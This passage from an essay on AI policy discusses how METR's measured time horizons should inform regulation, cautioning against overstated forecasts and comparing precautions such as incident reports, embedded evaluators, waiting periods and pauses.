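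Overstated claims can also damage the case for having any rules. Anyone who had extrapolated shrinking doubling times from METR's January figures would have predicted time horizons of over 600 hours by November, but METR measured up to 27 hours. Progress had been extremely fast, yet a politician who had repeated the prediction would have looked foolish. Becker himself said METR's staff were "increasingly nervous about the measurements". Campaigners can avoid this danger by citing the measured doubling time, which supports most of their case without a forecast of further acceleration.

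A government that waited for clear evidence of a double exponential before acting would get that evidence too late to use. If the growth rate does double every two years, METR would need a little over two years of results from new models to show it clearly. By then, AI's time horizon would exceed ten years of work, and it would have reached one working year at least seven months earlier.

This doesn't justify every precaution, because some would do more harm than others if progress slows. Incident reports and embedded evaluators would do little harm and would still be useful. A long pause would delay great benefits if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A waiting period would do less harm than a long pause but more than reports or evaluators, and Amodei's version would let a qualified agency lengthen it as new measurements came in.
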